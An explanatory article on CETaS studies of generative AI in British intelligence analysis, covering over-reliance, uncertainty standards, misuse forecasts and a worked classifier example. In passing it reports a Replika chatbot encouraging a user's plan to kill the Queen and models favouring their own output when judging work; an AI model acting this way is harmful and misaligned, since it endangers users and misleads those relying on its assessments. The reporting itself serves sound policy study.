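# CETaS reports on generative AI, intelligence analysis and strategic decision-making

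## CETaS, British intelligence assessment and the 2023 article on language models

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a research centre in London. It is part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national body for research on artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. CETaS studies what new technologies mean for British security policy. Since 2023 it has published several studies of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt. Four of them are relevant to how far intelligence analysts, and the ministers who read their work, can rely on such systems. The first is a July 2023 article on large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A report on the security risks of generative AI followed later that year. CETaS then published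 a 2024 report on telling ministers how far to trust intelligence that AI helped to produce, and a 2025 report on AI for strategic warning, which means notice of a war, coup or similar upheaval early enough to act on.

### Who pays for CETaS and who sets its questions

The Alan Turing Institute launched CETaS in June 2022. Paul Killworth, the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, welcomed it as "an innovative approach" in techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state body that distributes research funding, funds the institute through one of its research councils, according to UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) credit the institute's Defence and Security Programme with supporting their research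 for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, the third of the four publications.

The agencies that CETaS advises are also its clients and sometimes its co-authors. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which writes assessments for the prime minister, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the 2024 report. GCHQ's chief data scientist co-wrote the 2023 article. MI5, the domestic security service, made its partnership with The Alan Turing Institute public in 2022, as The Stack reported. The institute calls itself independent, for example in its September 2026 job advertisement *Chief Technology Officer*, and Hughes and colleagues state that the views in their report are their own. These ties mean that the agencies chose some of the questions, but they don't show that any agency altered a finding.

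In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary, called on the whole institute to refocus on defence and security, CETaS's field, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks*. Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding if it did not. By 15 August the institute had agreed to "step up" that work, as Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported.

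UKRI then reviewed the institute and published the results in April 2026 in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The reviewers found clear scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The new chief executive, George Williamson, who previously ran the government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies, said in October that national resilience would be the main focus (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). By the end of November reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). CETaS was already part of the institute's defence and security work, so the new focus probably favours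 it. The new focus also leaves the institute closer to the agencies than it was when the 2023 and 2024 studies came out.

### Why British assessments state their doubts

Hughes and colleagues describe British intelligence work, in simplified form, as four stages. Government sets out what it needs to know (tasking). The agencies gather material (collection). Assessment bodies such as the JIO weigh that material with everything else available (all-source assessment), and the finished product goes to decision-makers (dissemination). In practice the stages overlap. AI can be used in collection or assessment, and in either case the assessment staff must put its output in context and explain its limits to the reader.

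The Joint Intelligence Organisation uses the analogy of a jigsaw to explain what assessment adds to analysis. Analysis involves finding the pieces and fitting them together, while assessment involves understanding the whole picture even when some pieces are missing. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which brings together senior representatives from across government, reviews and endorses the assessment.

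In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons that claimed, among other things, that Iraq could deploy some weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes. Britain went to war the following year. In his 2004 review of the intelligence, Lord Butler found that the dossier had omitted the JIC's warnings about the limits of what it knew, which he called a "serious weakness" (RFE/RL, 2004). His committee found no evidence that officials had deliberately distorted the JIC's reports, but it concluded that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). Hughes and colleagues note that Butler also found that several of the JIC's own key judgements did not properly reflect the weakness of the underlying intelligence.

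Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which had a much wider remit and reported in 2016, agreed with Butler on this point. Blair had presented the judgements to Parliament with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify, and the JIC should have made clear to him that it had not established the case beyond doubt. An analyst who reasons honestly can still mislead a minister if the analyst's doubts are not passed on.

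In response to Butler the government created the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in 2005. This office, inside the JIO, sets standards and training for a profession of more than 1,700 analysts. Its central text, *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), contains eight requirements:

- Independent: analysts resist any pressure to shape a judgement to a policy or agenda.
- Clear: readers can find the key judgements quickly and can tell evidence from assumption.
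- Comprehensive: the assessment draws on all available and relevant sources, and allows for gaps and deception.
- Auditable: analysts keep a fully referenced version, including the evidence that points the other way.
- Relevant: the product answers the question the customer asked.
- Rigorous: analysts set out rival hypotheses, test them and record the work.
- Objective: analysts examine their own assumptions and write judgements that events could prove wrong.
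- Timely: the product arrives while the customer can still use it.

The duty to express uncertainty comes under "clear", and analysts have two instruments for it. The Probability Yardstick ties ordinary phrases to ranges of probability. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the official guide, gives the current bands:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
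| Highly unlikely | about 10% to about 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to about 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts write the phrase rather than the number because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and "55%" would look more precise than it is. There are small gaps between the bands, so no phrase covers probabilities between 5% and 10%, for instance, or an exactly even chance. The scale also discourages sentences that sound like judgements but commit the writer to nothing, such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen".

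The second instrument is the Analytical Confidence Rating, which is high, moderate or low. It measures how sound and stable the foundations of a judgement are. Analysts base it on three factors: the information base (what sources they have), analytical rigour (how they examined those sources), and complexity and volatility (how complicated the subject is and how fast it is changing). They accompany the rating with a short statement of where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it.

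An analyst might write, "It is highly likely that the government of country A will fall before the end of the year (low confidence)." "Highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90%. Low confidence means the estimate rests on weak evidence, perhaps a single new source in a capital where alliances shift every week, so one more report could lower it to "unlikely". With high confidence the probability would be the same, but a minister could plan around it with less fear that it will change. Analysts who know a subject thoroughly may also have high confidence that something is only a realistic possibility.

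### What the July 2023 article proposed

In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, CETaS published *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta. The report examined what analysts need before they can trust machine learning systems.

Carter returned to the subject in a July 2023 article with Adam C, GCHQ's chief data scientist. A version for the trade association techUK, *Large language models and intelligence analysis* (Adam C and Carter, 2024), begins with the dangers. Attackers can trick a model into harmful output, staff can feed secrets into a public chatbot, and almost anyone can now produce convincing disinformation. Adam C and Carter see five uses for the models if agencies can manage those risks.

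Two of the five uses would suit any large organisation. LLMs can serve as office assistants that complete sentences, proofread emails and take over repetitive tasks, and they can write software. The advice on software was guarded, and GCHQ was encouraging its cybersecurity analysts to study LLM-written code for vulnerabilities. The third use is drafting intelligence reports. The fourth is knowledge search, in which a model would extract facts from huge collections of text, track how those facts change over time and identify the most influential people and organisations. Adam C and Carter call this "game-changing". The fifth is text analytics, in which an analyst could ask for a summary on a theme and then ask for more detail step by step.

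Adam C and Carter thought it unlikely that anyone would trust LLMs to produce finished reports for the foreseeable future. The models might help with early drafts, much like "an extremely junior analyst" whose work needs supervision and substantial revision before release. News outlets picked up the quoted phrase, which applies only to this third use.

The article argued that LLMs had to improve on three criteria before they could enter everyday intelligence work. Helpfulness is the ability to follow instructions. Harmlessness means not causing harm, whether through biased or toxic output or through errors that lead a user to act badly. Honesty means not giving convincing but false answers. The article's most important observation is that users may accept these falsehoods unless they know more than the tool. The comparison with a junior analyst depends on the user having that knowledge, since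 supervising a junior works because the senior can usually see what is wrong with the draft.

The article also argues that a model should give sources that an analyst can verify and explain how it reached its conclusions, including the evidence for and against them. It should take in new information quickly, whereas the models of 2023 held only what they had learned in training. It should also handle long chains of reasoning and several kinds of data at once, and resist tampering far better. The first requirement resembles PHIA's "auditable" standard, which already requires human analysts to reference both supporting and contradictory evidence. An LLM's paragraph without sources fails that standard even when every sentence in it is true. CETaS's next report, later in 2023, found generative AI too unreliable for the highest-stakes uses.

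### How the comparison has aged

The comparison was fair for 2023. A month before the article appeared, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023), in *What ChatGPT Can and Can’t Do for Intelligence*, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on analysts' tasks. In the most demanding task, they asked it whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. They gave it the eight steps of a standard technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. They also gave it background on the war, because its training data stopped in 2021. GPT-4 produced three hypotheses, made a matrix showing which evidence fitted each one, and concluded that Russia would most likely use its nuclear weapons only as a bargaining tool. The researchers compared the result to a first draft from an entry-level analyst.

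Other trials had similar results. GPT-4 summarised news articles quickly, but Coulthart and colleagues could supply only two at a time. When they had it play a fictional American extremist surrounded by police, its answers were shallow until they added details such as an officer ten feet away and a dog. It did better as a critic. Given the Iran section of a published US threat assessment, it suggested adding a timeline for a possible nuclear weapon. The researchers warned analysts not to use ChatGPT as a store of knowledge. Their trials were demonstrations, without scores or a comparison group of human analysts, but they reached almost the same conclusion as Adam C and Carter using a different method.

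Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, thought the verdict "far too conservative". In *AI Spy*, a short piece for the British defence site Wavell Room, Payne pointed to early research on what some were calling machine psychology. GPT-4 did well at recognising that people can hold false beliefs, and language models guessed the emotions of characters in short fictional scenes better than many people. Payne concluded that such models might help spies work out what others are thinking, and how to influence or deceive them.

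Part of this objection is aimed at the newspapers. Payne quotes The Telegraph's summary, that chatbots could replace only "extremely junior" analysts, and takes the article to be about dull office work, overlooking the knowledge search that the article ranked highly. Payne also focuses on reading and manipulating a target, which is work for an agency that recruits agents, whereas an assessment body has to tell a minister what is probably true. Payne cites researchers who found that priming a model with anxious language made its later decisions more racist and ageist. This should worry an assessment body, because if the mood of the source material can affect a model's judgement, the model will have trouble meeting the "objective" standard. Still, Payne expected the models to improve quickly with each generation, and they did.

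Some of the article's technical requirements quickly became outdated. Adam C and Carter wanted "live" updating of the model itself, but developers found it easier to let models search the web and read documents when answering a question. Adam C and Carter also suspected that complex reasoning might require a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic logic, but most of the progress has come from training language models to work through problems at length.

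The 2023 article did not list continued access to a model among its conditions, although an agency that carefully checks a model's sources can still lose access to it suddenly. By 2026 this had become a concern. In June the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to the top models of Anthropic, an American AI company. Stan reported that Williamson, the Turing's new head, cited political and commercial pressures in arguing that Britain should not depend solely on systems it cannot inspect or control.

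Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. It is therefore risky for an agency to save time by having one model check another's draft, and a human supervisor still has to check it. As the drafts improve, fewer supervisors will know enough to find the mistakes in them, a problem Adam C and Carter raised in their 2023 discussion of honesty.

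## The 2023 report on misuse, careless adoption and over-reliance

In December 2023, CETaS returned to the problem of people using tools that draw on more knowledge than the users have. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023) considers national security as a whole. Much of it concerns criminals, terrorists and hostile states, but the more original part concerns the damage well-meaning people might do by adopting the technology carelessly and believing its output.

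### What the interviews can establish

Between June and September 2023 the team held interviews and focus groups with 50 people ("more than 50" in the summary) from government, industry, universities and civil society. They chose the first participants for their expertise and found others by snowball sampling, in which existing participants lead researchers to new ones. They also reviewed the literature, held a half-day workshop on terrorism and tried out two pieces of software. The team acknowledge that having no dedicated legal expert limited their analysis of the law.

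Interviews like these are good for finding out what worries people who see different parts of a problem, and anonymity probably made the officials franker. But they can't measure how often a harm occurs or how likely it is. Disinformation, for instance, came up more than any other risk, but it was already on many people's minds because elections were approaching in Britain, America and India. Snowball sampling also tends to recruit people who know each other and may think alike. And because Janjeva and colleagues often write "many interviewees" without giving a number, readers can't tell whether they mean a large majority or a dozen outspoken people.

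### Old threats, faster and larger

The 2023 report mainly argues that generative AI makes existing threats faster and larger, and creates few new ones. The aim was to dampen "unwarranted hysteria" and direct attention to where the technology makes a real difference. The report sorts malicious uses into threats to digital, physical and political security, following a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others.

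Fraud is their best example in the digital category. Fraudsters used to choose between writing one careful letter to a rich target and sending the same clumsy email to a million people, nearly all of whom would ignore it. A language model can write a careful letter to each of the million. Janjeva and colleagues found clear agreement that fraudsters would gain from this. The Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, has since reported that generative AI made attackers quicker at phishing, deepfakes and investment scams without making them "smarter", according to Help Net Security's *Malicious actors’ GenAI use has yet to match the hype*.

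The physical category covers help with weapons and the radicalisation of people who may turn violent. In October 2023 a court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had broken into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, to nine years. Before the break-in he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika, and Sarai had encouraged the plan. Researchers at the University of Surrey found that Replika tends to accentuate users' existing negative feelings, which fits the idea of an amplifier. Janjeva and colleagues still doubted that chatbots would do much recruiting, because radicalisation usually starts with a trusted contact and requires empathy and humour. The Chail case is some evidence against this, since Sarai seems to have been something close to a trusted contact.

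In the political category, videos with AI-generated voices of politicians spread just before Slovakia's election in September 2023, which left fact-checkers little time to respond. But one official told the researchers that a state running a disinformation campaign still has to get its material in front of people, and generative AI doesn't help with that. Investigators also tend to find such campaigns by looking at how accounts behave together, which works whether a person or an AI wrote the posts.

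The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* describes the threat in much the same way. It rates digital risks as the most likely to materialise and the highest in impact, and says generative AI will "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers carry out "previously unattainable attacks". The word "amplify" doesn't fully capture this threat, because an attack that defenders already know can still be new to the person carrying it out, and a defence that copes with a few skilled attackers may fail against thousands of mediocre ones. Police who investigate child abuse images face a version of this problem. If they can't tell a generated image from a photograph, they may spend scarce time looking for a child who does not exist and overlook a real one.

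### Who can afford a mistake

Janjeva and colleagues judged generative AI "too unreliable and error-prone" for the highest-stakes work in national security, but they expected it to be useful to Britain's enemies. Both can be true because mistakes do less harm to attackers than to defenders.

A criminal gang can tolerate far more errors from a model than an intelligence agency can. If only one in a hundred of the fraudulent emails a model writes is convincing, a gang that sends 10,000 still gets 100 convincing ones and loses almost nothing on the rest. But an agency might use a model that is right 99% of the time to sort 10,000 reports of suspicious activity, and it would still misfile 100 of them, any of which may concern a real attack.

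The argument works best for attacks that are cheap and easy to repeat. It is weaker for the most skilled attackers, and Mercer and Watson (2024) help to show why in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a CETaS briefing on malicious software. They note that malware is of no further use once antivirus software has quarantined it, and that a method of exploiting a software flaw can sell for up to $7 million. A state could therefore waste an expensive method because a model wrote sloppy code.

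Mistakes in some defensive uses, on the other hand, do little harm. An analyst who asks for a summary and then reads the documents anyway loses a few minutes if the summary is bad. Janjeva and colleagues therefore restricted their verdict to uses where the model would have to make a decision, or where an agency must be able to explain itself to its overseers. They wanted governments to set "red lines" in advance for cases such as nuclear command. Several interviewees disliked red lines in general, and one thought it better to let standards evolve than to pick a line that nobody could defend in the long term. Janjeva and colleagues accepted the point, provided that testing and disclosure worked well.

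### Accidents and over-reliance

Many interviewees thought accidents were a bigger threat than adversaries. Janjeva and colleagues attribute these accidents to "improper AI adoption", by which they mean "the inappropriate and misguided attainment and deployment of AI systems". Security services learned to look for people who intended harm because few people used to have access to the most advanced technology, but now almost anyone can use a powerful model. One interviewee with experience as a developer expected accidents to cause the worst catastrophes in the long run.

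Fear of missing out adds to the risk of careless adoption. Some interviewees trusted the operational staff in defence and infrastructure, who are cautious by habit, but had doubts about senior officials whose job is to save money or gain an advantage. Keeping generative AI out of a power station's control system is only a partial safeguard, because engineers and suppliers may still use it for emails and design documents, and an error that starts there is hard to trace.

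Janjeva and colleagues use the Post Office scandal as a cautionary tale, although it involved no AI. Over 14 years, prosecutors charged more than 700 sub-postmasters with theft and false accounting, based mainly on data from Horizon, a faulty computer system. The case is good evidence that institutions can believe a machine over hundreds of honest people, but neither it nor the interviews can show how often generative AI will have the same effect.

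Over-reliance means accepting an AI output with less checking than its reliability warrants. Janjeva and colleagues draw on a 2023 paper by Talboy and Fuller, who found a strong association between a system's use of natural language and how competent people think it is. Judging people's competence by their fluency is reasonable, because someone who writes fluently about a subject has usually studied it. A language model is just as fluent when it is wrong, so the reader loses a familiar warning sign and becomes reluctant to object. In a 2022 review for Microsoft, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu found that users also change their actions to match an AI system's recommendations.

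Telling staff to be suspicious of everything would not solve this. Earlier CETaS studies had pointed out that analysts who trust a tool too little will ignore its output, so the agency gains nothing from having it.

### What the models could do in 2023

Janjeva and colleagues thought generative AI could be useful in intelligence analysis, mainly by making individual analysts more productive. In one American military test, an AI tool took ten minutes to handle a request for information that can occupy several staff for hours or days.

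Janjeva and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kenneth Payne, the critic of the July 2023 article. Payne took an open-source model whose training data ended before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, had it play an all-source analyst, and asked why Putin might invade. According to its output, Putin's personal beliefs, tolerance of risk and long-term vision would play a significant role, and an invasion might succeed at first but would struggle to meet its long-term aims. They place this in the middle of expert opinion at the time. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because almost nothing that happened afterwards could have proved the first claim wrong, so that claim would not meet PHIA's "objective" standard.

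The team used llm_osint for the first of its own trials. This free program compiles a dossier on a named person from the open web. It first searches for basic facts such as age, education and employment, then uses those facts to generate more specific questions, for example about a politician's voting history or a celebrity's recent reviews. The user can ask questions about the finished dossier, and no step requires coding skill.

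The team asked the program for a phishing email to Alan Turing. It wrote a polite wartime letter from an invented Cambridge professor, who wants to see Turing's methods against Enigma and offers Sir Charles Babbage as a referee. Babbage died in 1871, so the letter would hardly have fooled Turing, but it might have fooled someone busier or less well informed. The sender could also have tried again.

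When a search returned the wrong information, the program quickly detected the error and tried different wording. It did worse with a famous actor's Instagram account. It found two follower counts, 2.6 million and 8.4 million, and the dossier gave the number as a range between them. The lower figure was several years old, and a human analyst would have checked the dates. This error is a problem for intelligence work because a range looks like real uncertainty even when one source is just out of date.

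The second trial, which the team adapted from an existing project, concerned synthetic data, which are invented records used when real ones are scarce or too sensitive. Language models, including GPT-4, played the inhabitants of a virtual village called Willowbrook. The villagers kept plausible daily schedules, served customers in the café and introduced themselves to strangers. Their conversations scored well for flow and relevance but were too cheerful, because chatbots are trained to be encouraging. Instructions about tone only partly fixed this.

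Keeping the village consistent was harder. One villager was working in the library and having lunch in the café at the same moment. When two villagers discussed breakfast, the system stored a summary from each one's point of view. According to one summary they had decided on pancakes, and according to the other they had already eaten them. Later conversations built on both versions, so a small ambiguity grew into a contradiction. If an agency used such records to train a system to recognise normal behaviour, the system would treat being in two places at once as normal.

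The team concluded that such systems were better suited to assisting people than to directing anything. They did not score either trial against human analysts, and the models are now several generations old. The kinds of error they found are more useful today than their estimate of the models' capabilities.

### The recommendations and what became of them

Janjeva and colleagues addressed recommendations to much of the British government. The main ones were:

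| Addressee | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Agencies that use language models for analysis | Put explicit warnings about accuracy and reliability in the interface; work out how the models affect warrants and legal compliance |
| Agencies that commission autonomous agents | Keep a human in the loop; record the agent's actions and decisions; document the worst it could do; display warnings at every stage |
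| AI Safety Institute | Evaluate how people and institutions use a system, as well as what the model can do; keep a central register of documents describing each model |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Cabinet Office | Write guidance on safe use that matches users' technical skill |
| Government departments | Appoint liaisons to run practice sessions in isolated test environments |
| Electoral Commission and Ofcom, the communications regulator | Develop rules for political parties' use of generative AI before the next general election |
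| Home Office and Counter Terrorism Policing | Commission research on how terrorists use generative AI |

The interface warning is the easiest of these to add and probably the weakest. If the same warning appears on every output, it can't help an analyst spot the wrong one. The requirements for autonomous agents (models connected to tools that let them plan and carry out a task with little human control) go further. Janjeva and colleagues thought that such agents lacked the ordinary sense of risk that stops people from doing foolish things that no rule forbids. Having to write down the worst case at least makes someone think about what the agent has permission to do.

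British agencies collect some digital intelligence under warrants, and must purge it from their systems when the warrants expire. They can find and delete the relevant records in a database, but a language model has no such records because training spreads each document's influence across a vast number of numerical settings. Janjeva and colleagues wanted agencies to support research on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples. Agencies can avoid part of the problem by keeping collected material in an ordinary database for the model to read when an analyst asks a question, instead of training the model on it. This does not help with personal information that the developer scraped from the internet before the agency acquired the model.

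Some of this work was already under way. The Cabinet Office had told civil servants in June 2023 to verify AI outputs. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), opened in November 2023 with testing as one of its core functions. It has tracked cyber capabilities with progressively harder tests since 2023, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

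Across the field, evaluators have paid much less attention to users. CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, an article from a British security research centre, reports that 85.6% of evaluations concern what models can do, 9.1% concern effects on society, and only 5.3% concern how people interact with models. Over-reliance, the risk that Janjeva and colleagues stressed, falls into this last category, which evaluators test least.

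### From amplifiers to inflection points

Even if generative AI only amplifies threats, a government needs to know when one of them might suddenly grow. In the July 2024 briefing *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues tried to forecast these inflection points for malicious code, radicalisation and attack planning. CREST describes an inflection point as a moment when risk rises non-linearly because of a technical breakthrough, a change in regulation or a new application. Examples include a model that can write sophisticated malware by itself and a model with enough social awareness to be useful for extremist messaging.

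The briefing also considered how ready attackers are to adopt new technology. A new capability matters little if the people who might misuse it distrust it or already have something that works. The December 2023 report touched on this when it cited a workshop participant who thought that jihadists, who care about authenticity, would not readily trust a chatbot with their message, while extreme right-wing groups might mind less. In 2024 CETaS made such preferences part of the method and wanted evaluators to use intelligence about how malicious groups work.

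### The forecast on cyberattack

In June 2024 Mercer and Watson thought that generative AI had not yet reached an inflection point for malicious code. They argued that it could not find and exploit software flaws by itself, because it reasoned poorly and because the best malware is too valuable to appear in public training data. They had noticed no rise in novel malware since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In one study, agents running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of published flaws, but Mercer and Watson suspected that the agents had looked up the answers, because they could search the web and public exploits existed for 11 of the flaws.

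That was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2024, but it went too far to add that the transformer, the design behind these language models, could not fully support reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose language model. It had autonomously found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

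People disagree about how much this changes real attacks. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that a month after the release, some security specialists thought the wider reaction was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that skilled people still had to direct the models and check the results. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matches the first version of Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to a survey of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That makes Mythos less exceptional, but it also means two companies have such a model.

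In 2023, Janjeva and colleagues expected AI to help less skilled attackers and to make attacks gradually more sophisticated. Later events have supported them more than Mercer and Watson. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was accelerating the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of threats, as Uren reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). The agencies also thought AI was lowering barriers for malicious actors. It is less clear whether the least skilled attackers gain most, since the strongest models have so far worked best for experts.

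The 2023 report left open whether AI would produce kinds of attack that even the best hackers had never thought of. Mythos alone does not settle that question, because human hackers already find unknown flaws in browsers. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and a mistake does them little harm because a developer can test a reported flaw and discard it if it is false.

### The forecast on unskilled attackers

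Janjeva and colleagues expected chatbots to be of limited use to an unskilled person trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. Dangerous laboratory work takes practical skill, and a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to tell whether the answer is right. A fraudster, by contrast, needs little more than good prose, which a language model supplies.

The models have since become much better at the written part. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing protocols and on laboratory troubleshooting. They have helped less with the practical part. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they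 completed a core set of biology tasks.

The CETaS forecast therefore held for at least a year and a half. But a trial of that size can miss a small effect, and developers have since released stronger models. Troubleshooting is probably the most important model ability to monitor, because a beginner whose experiment fails would normally need an experienced colleague to explain why.

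## The 2024 report on communicating uncertainty to decision-makers

Hughes and colleagues published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* in April 2024, after seven months of research for the JIO and GCHQ. They asked how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence", which is any insight that comes wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models, to ministers and senior officials. The senior officials in the study were more suspicious of AI than of their usual sources, although CETaS had worried in its previous major study, in 2023, that people would believe AI too readily.

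### The election exercise

The team reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In January 2024 they also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government talked through an invented crisis about election security. The officials received assessments based on the output of a classifier, a machine learning system that sorts items into categories. The team made up the classifier and its results but kept them technically plausible.

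According to Hughes and colleagues, the officials examined these findings much more closely than officials usually examine intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning they could not follow, and they wanted secret or open sources to back up its findings. A minority also asked how the developers had trained and tested the model, and how it had performed in the past. The officials generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have let the classifier trigger an investigation, but would not have taken high-stakes action on its output alone.

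Officials' technical knowledge varied widely, and those who knew the most led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it. One official admitted to knowing "so little about AI" and did not feel confident enough to decide. This is a serious problem for a government still trying to learn from the Iraq war. Chilcot wanted such serious decisions to come out of robust collective debate, and ministers need to follow a discussion of the evidence to be able to challenge it.

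The exercise is weak evidence of how government would behave in a real crisis. The team ran it once, with one kind of system, and acknowledge that officials may have acted differently because researchers were watching. They report no comparison group that received the same findings from a human source, so they did not measure how much of the extra scrutiny was due to AI. The scenario did not include language models, although the report's definition does. The officials' greater trust in AI to detect events may partly reflect the use of a classifier, which labels things but does not explain them.

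The exercise also measured trust rather than the quality of decisions. An official who wrongly rejects a sound warning looks as cautious as one who rightly rejects a false alarm.

### How AI strains the standards

Analysts must meet PHIA's eight standards whatever tools they use. The most awkward standard is that assessments be comprehensive, because AI can make them more or less so. Software that triages documents lets an analyst cover more of them, but Hughes and colleagues warn that a system tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same material and miss relevant information elsewhere.

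Analysis becomes less clear, objective and auditable when analysts can't tell which sources a model's output relies on or how reliable each source is. The problem gets worse when one model's output becomes another's input. A biased model can also influence what an agency collects. The new material then shares the model's bias, and the model gives higher confidence scores to its predictions about it.

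Relevance depends on an analyst who knows the subject better than the model and can spot an answer that misses the point, the condition Adam C and Carter set in 2023. Timeliness suffers if checking the output by hand takes as much time as the AI saved. The team also think that biased training data and analysts who defer to the AI threaten independence, but this stretches a standard meant to protect analysts from political pressure. A better example would be a model whose developer had decided how it should treat disputed political subjects.

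The report also describes how AI could contribute to three common errors of judgement. One is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A model trained on old military assessments may repeat them instead of assessing the present threat, and analysts may give higher ratings to the answers they expected. A tool that quickly returns a convenient answer also gives people less reason to look for another.

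Anchoring bias means that people give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive. In the report's example, an AI-enriched assessment predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers stay alarmed even after human analysts judge the risk to be lower. AI is fast, so its findings will often arrive first.

Availability bias means giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. For example, officials might ignore a good system because they have just seen news of a different one failing. This is a bias about AI more than one that AI amplifies, and it leads to too little trust instead of too much. All three examples are hypothetical, and the exercise did not test them.

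### From many measurements to one rating

Developers can supply far more performance figures for a classifier than a minister has time to read. Hughes and colleagues propose condensing them in stages, which they call "dimensionality reduction":

1. The analyst starts with the technical measurements. These include precision, which is the share of the model's flags that are correct, and recall, which is the share of the real cases that it finds. Both change with the threshold at which the model raises a flag. The analyst also needs to know where the model and its training data came from.
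2. The analyst reduces all this to two dimensions, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. The analyst combines those two into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which expresses the overall uncertainty about the model's outputs.
4. That rating helps the analyst choose a phrase from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement that goes with the Analytical Confidence Rating.

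This fits British practice because the minister sees familiar language and the analyst stays responsible for it. But the report gives no formula for the second or third step. Accuracy in its usual statistical sense can also hide what a minister most needs to know.

This example is invented and does not come from CETaS. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts about an election are fake. A classifier finds 90 of them, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine posts, which is 495. It labels 9,495 posts correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%, but only 90 of the 585 posts it flags, or about 15%, are fake.

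On the Yardstick, 95% is "almost certain" and 15% is "highly unlikely". An analyst who treated the classifier's 95% accuracy as the probability that a flagged post was fake would tell the minister that it was almost certainly fake, when it was probably genuine. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but would detect no fakes. Historic consistency would not reveal the problem either, because the classifier could be 95% accurate every month while most of its flags were wrong.

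The result depends on how common fakes are. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier would perform as follows:

| Fake posts in 10,000 | Accuracy | Flags that are correct | Yardstick phrase for a flagged post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 15% | Highly unlikely to be fake |
| 1,000 | 94.5% | 67% | Likely to be fake |
| 5,000 | 92.5% | 95% | Almost certain to be fake |

As fakes become more common, accuracy falls slightly, but each flag becomes far more likely to be right. The analyst needs an estimate of how many posts are fake in this election, which testing the model alone can't provide. Hughes and colleagues do expect analysts to see precision, the share of flags that are right, at the first stage. Their scheme could work if the guidance told analysts to adjust that share for the case at hand and carry it forward.

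The example also supports the officials' instincts. A flag raises the chance that a post is fake from 1% to 15%, and reading the 585 flagged posts takes much less time than reading all 10,000, so a flag is a good reason to investigate. If a second check of the same quality also flags the post, the chance rises to about 77%, provided the two checks make mistakes independently. The report suggests comparing the outputs of several models, but models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

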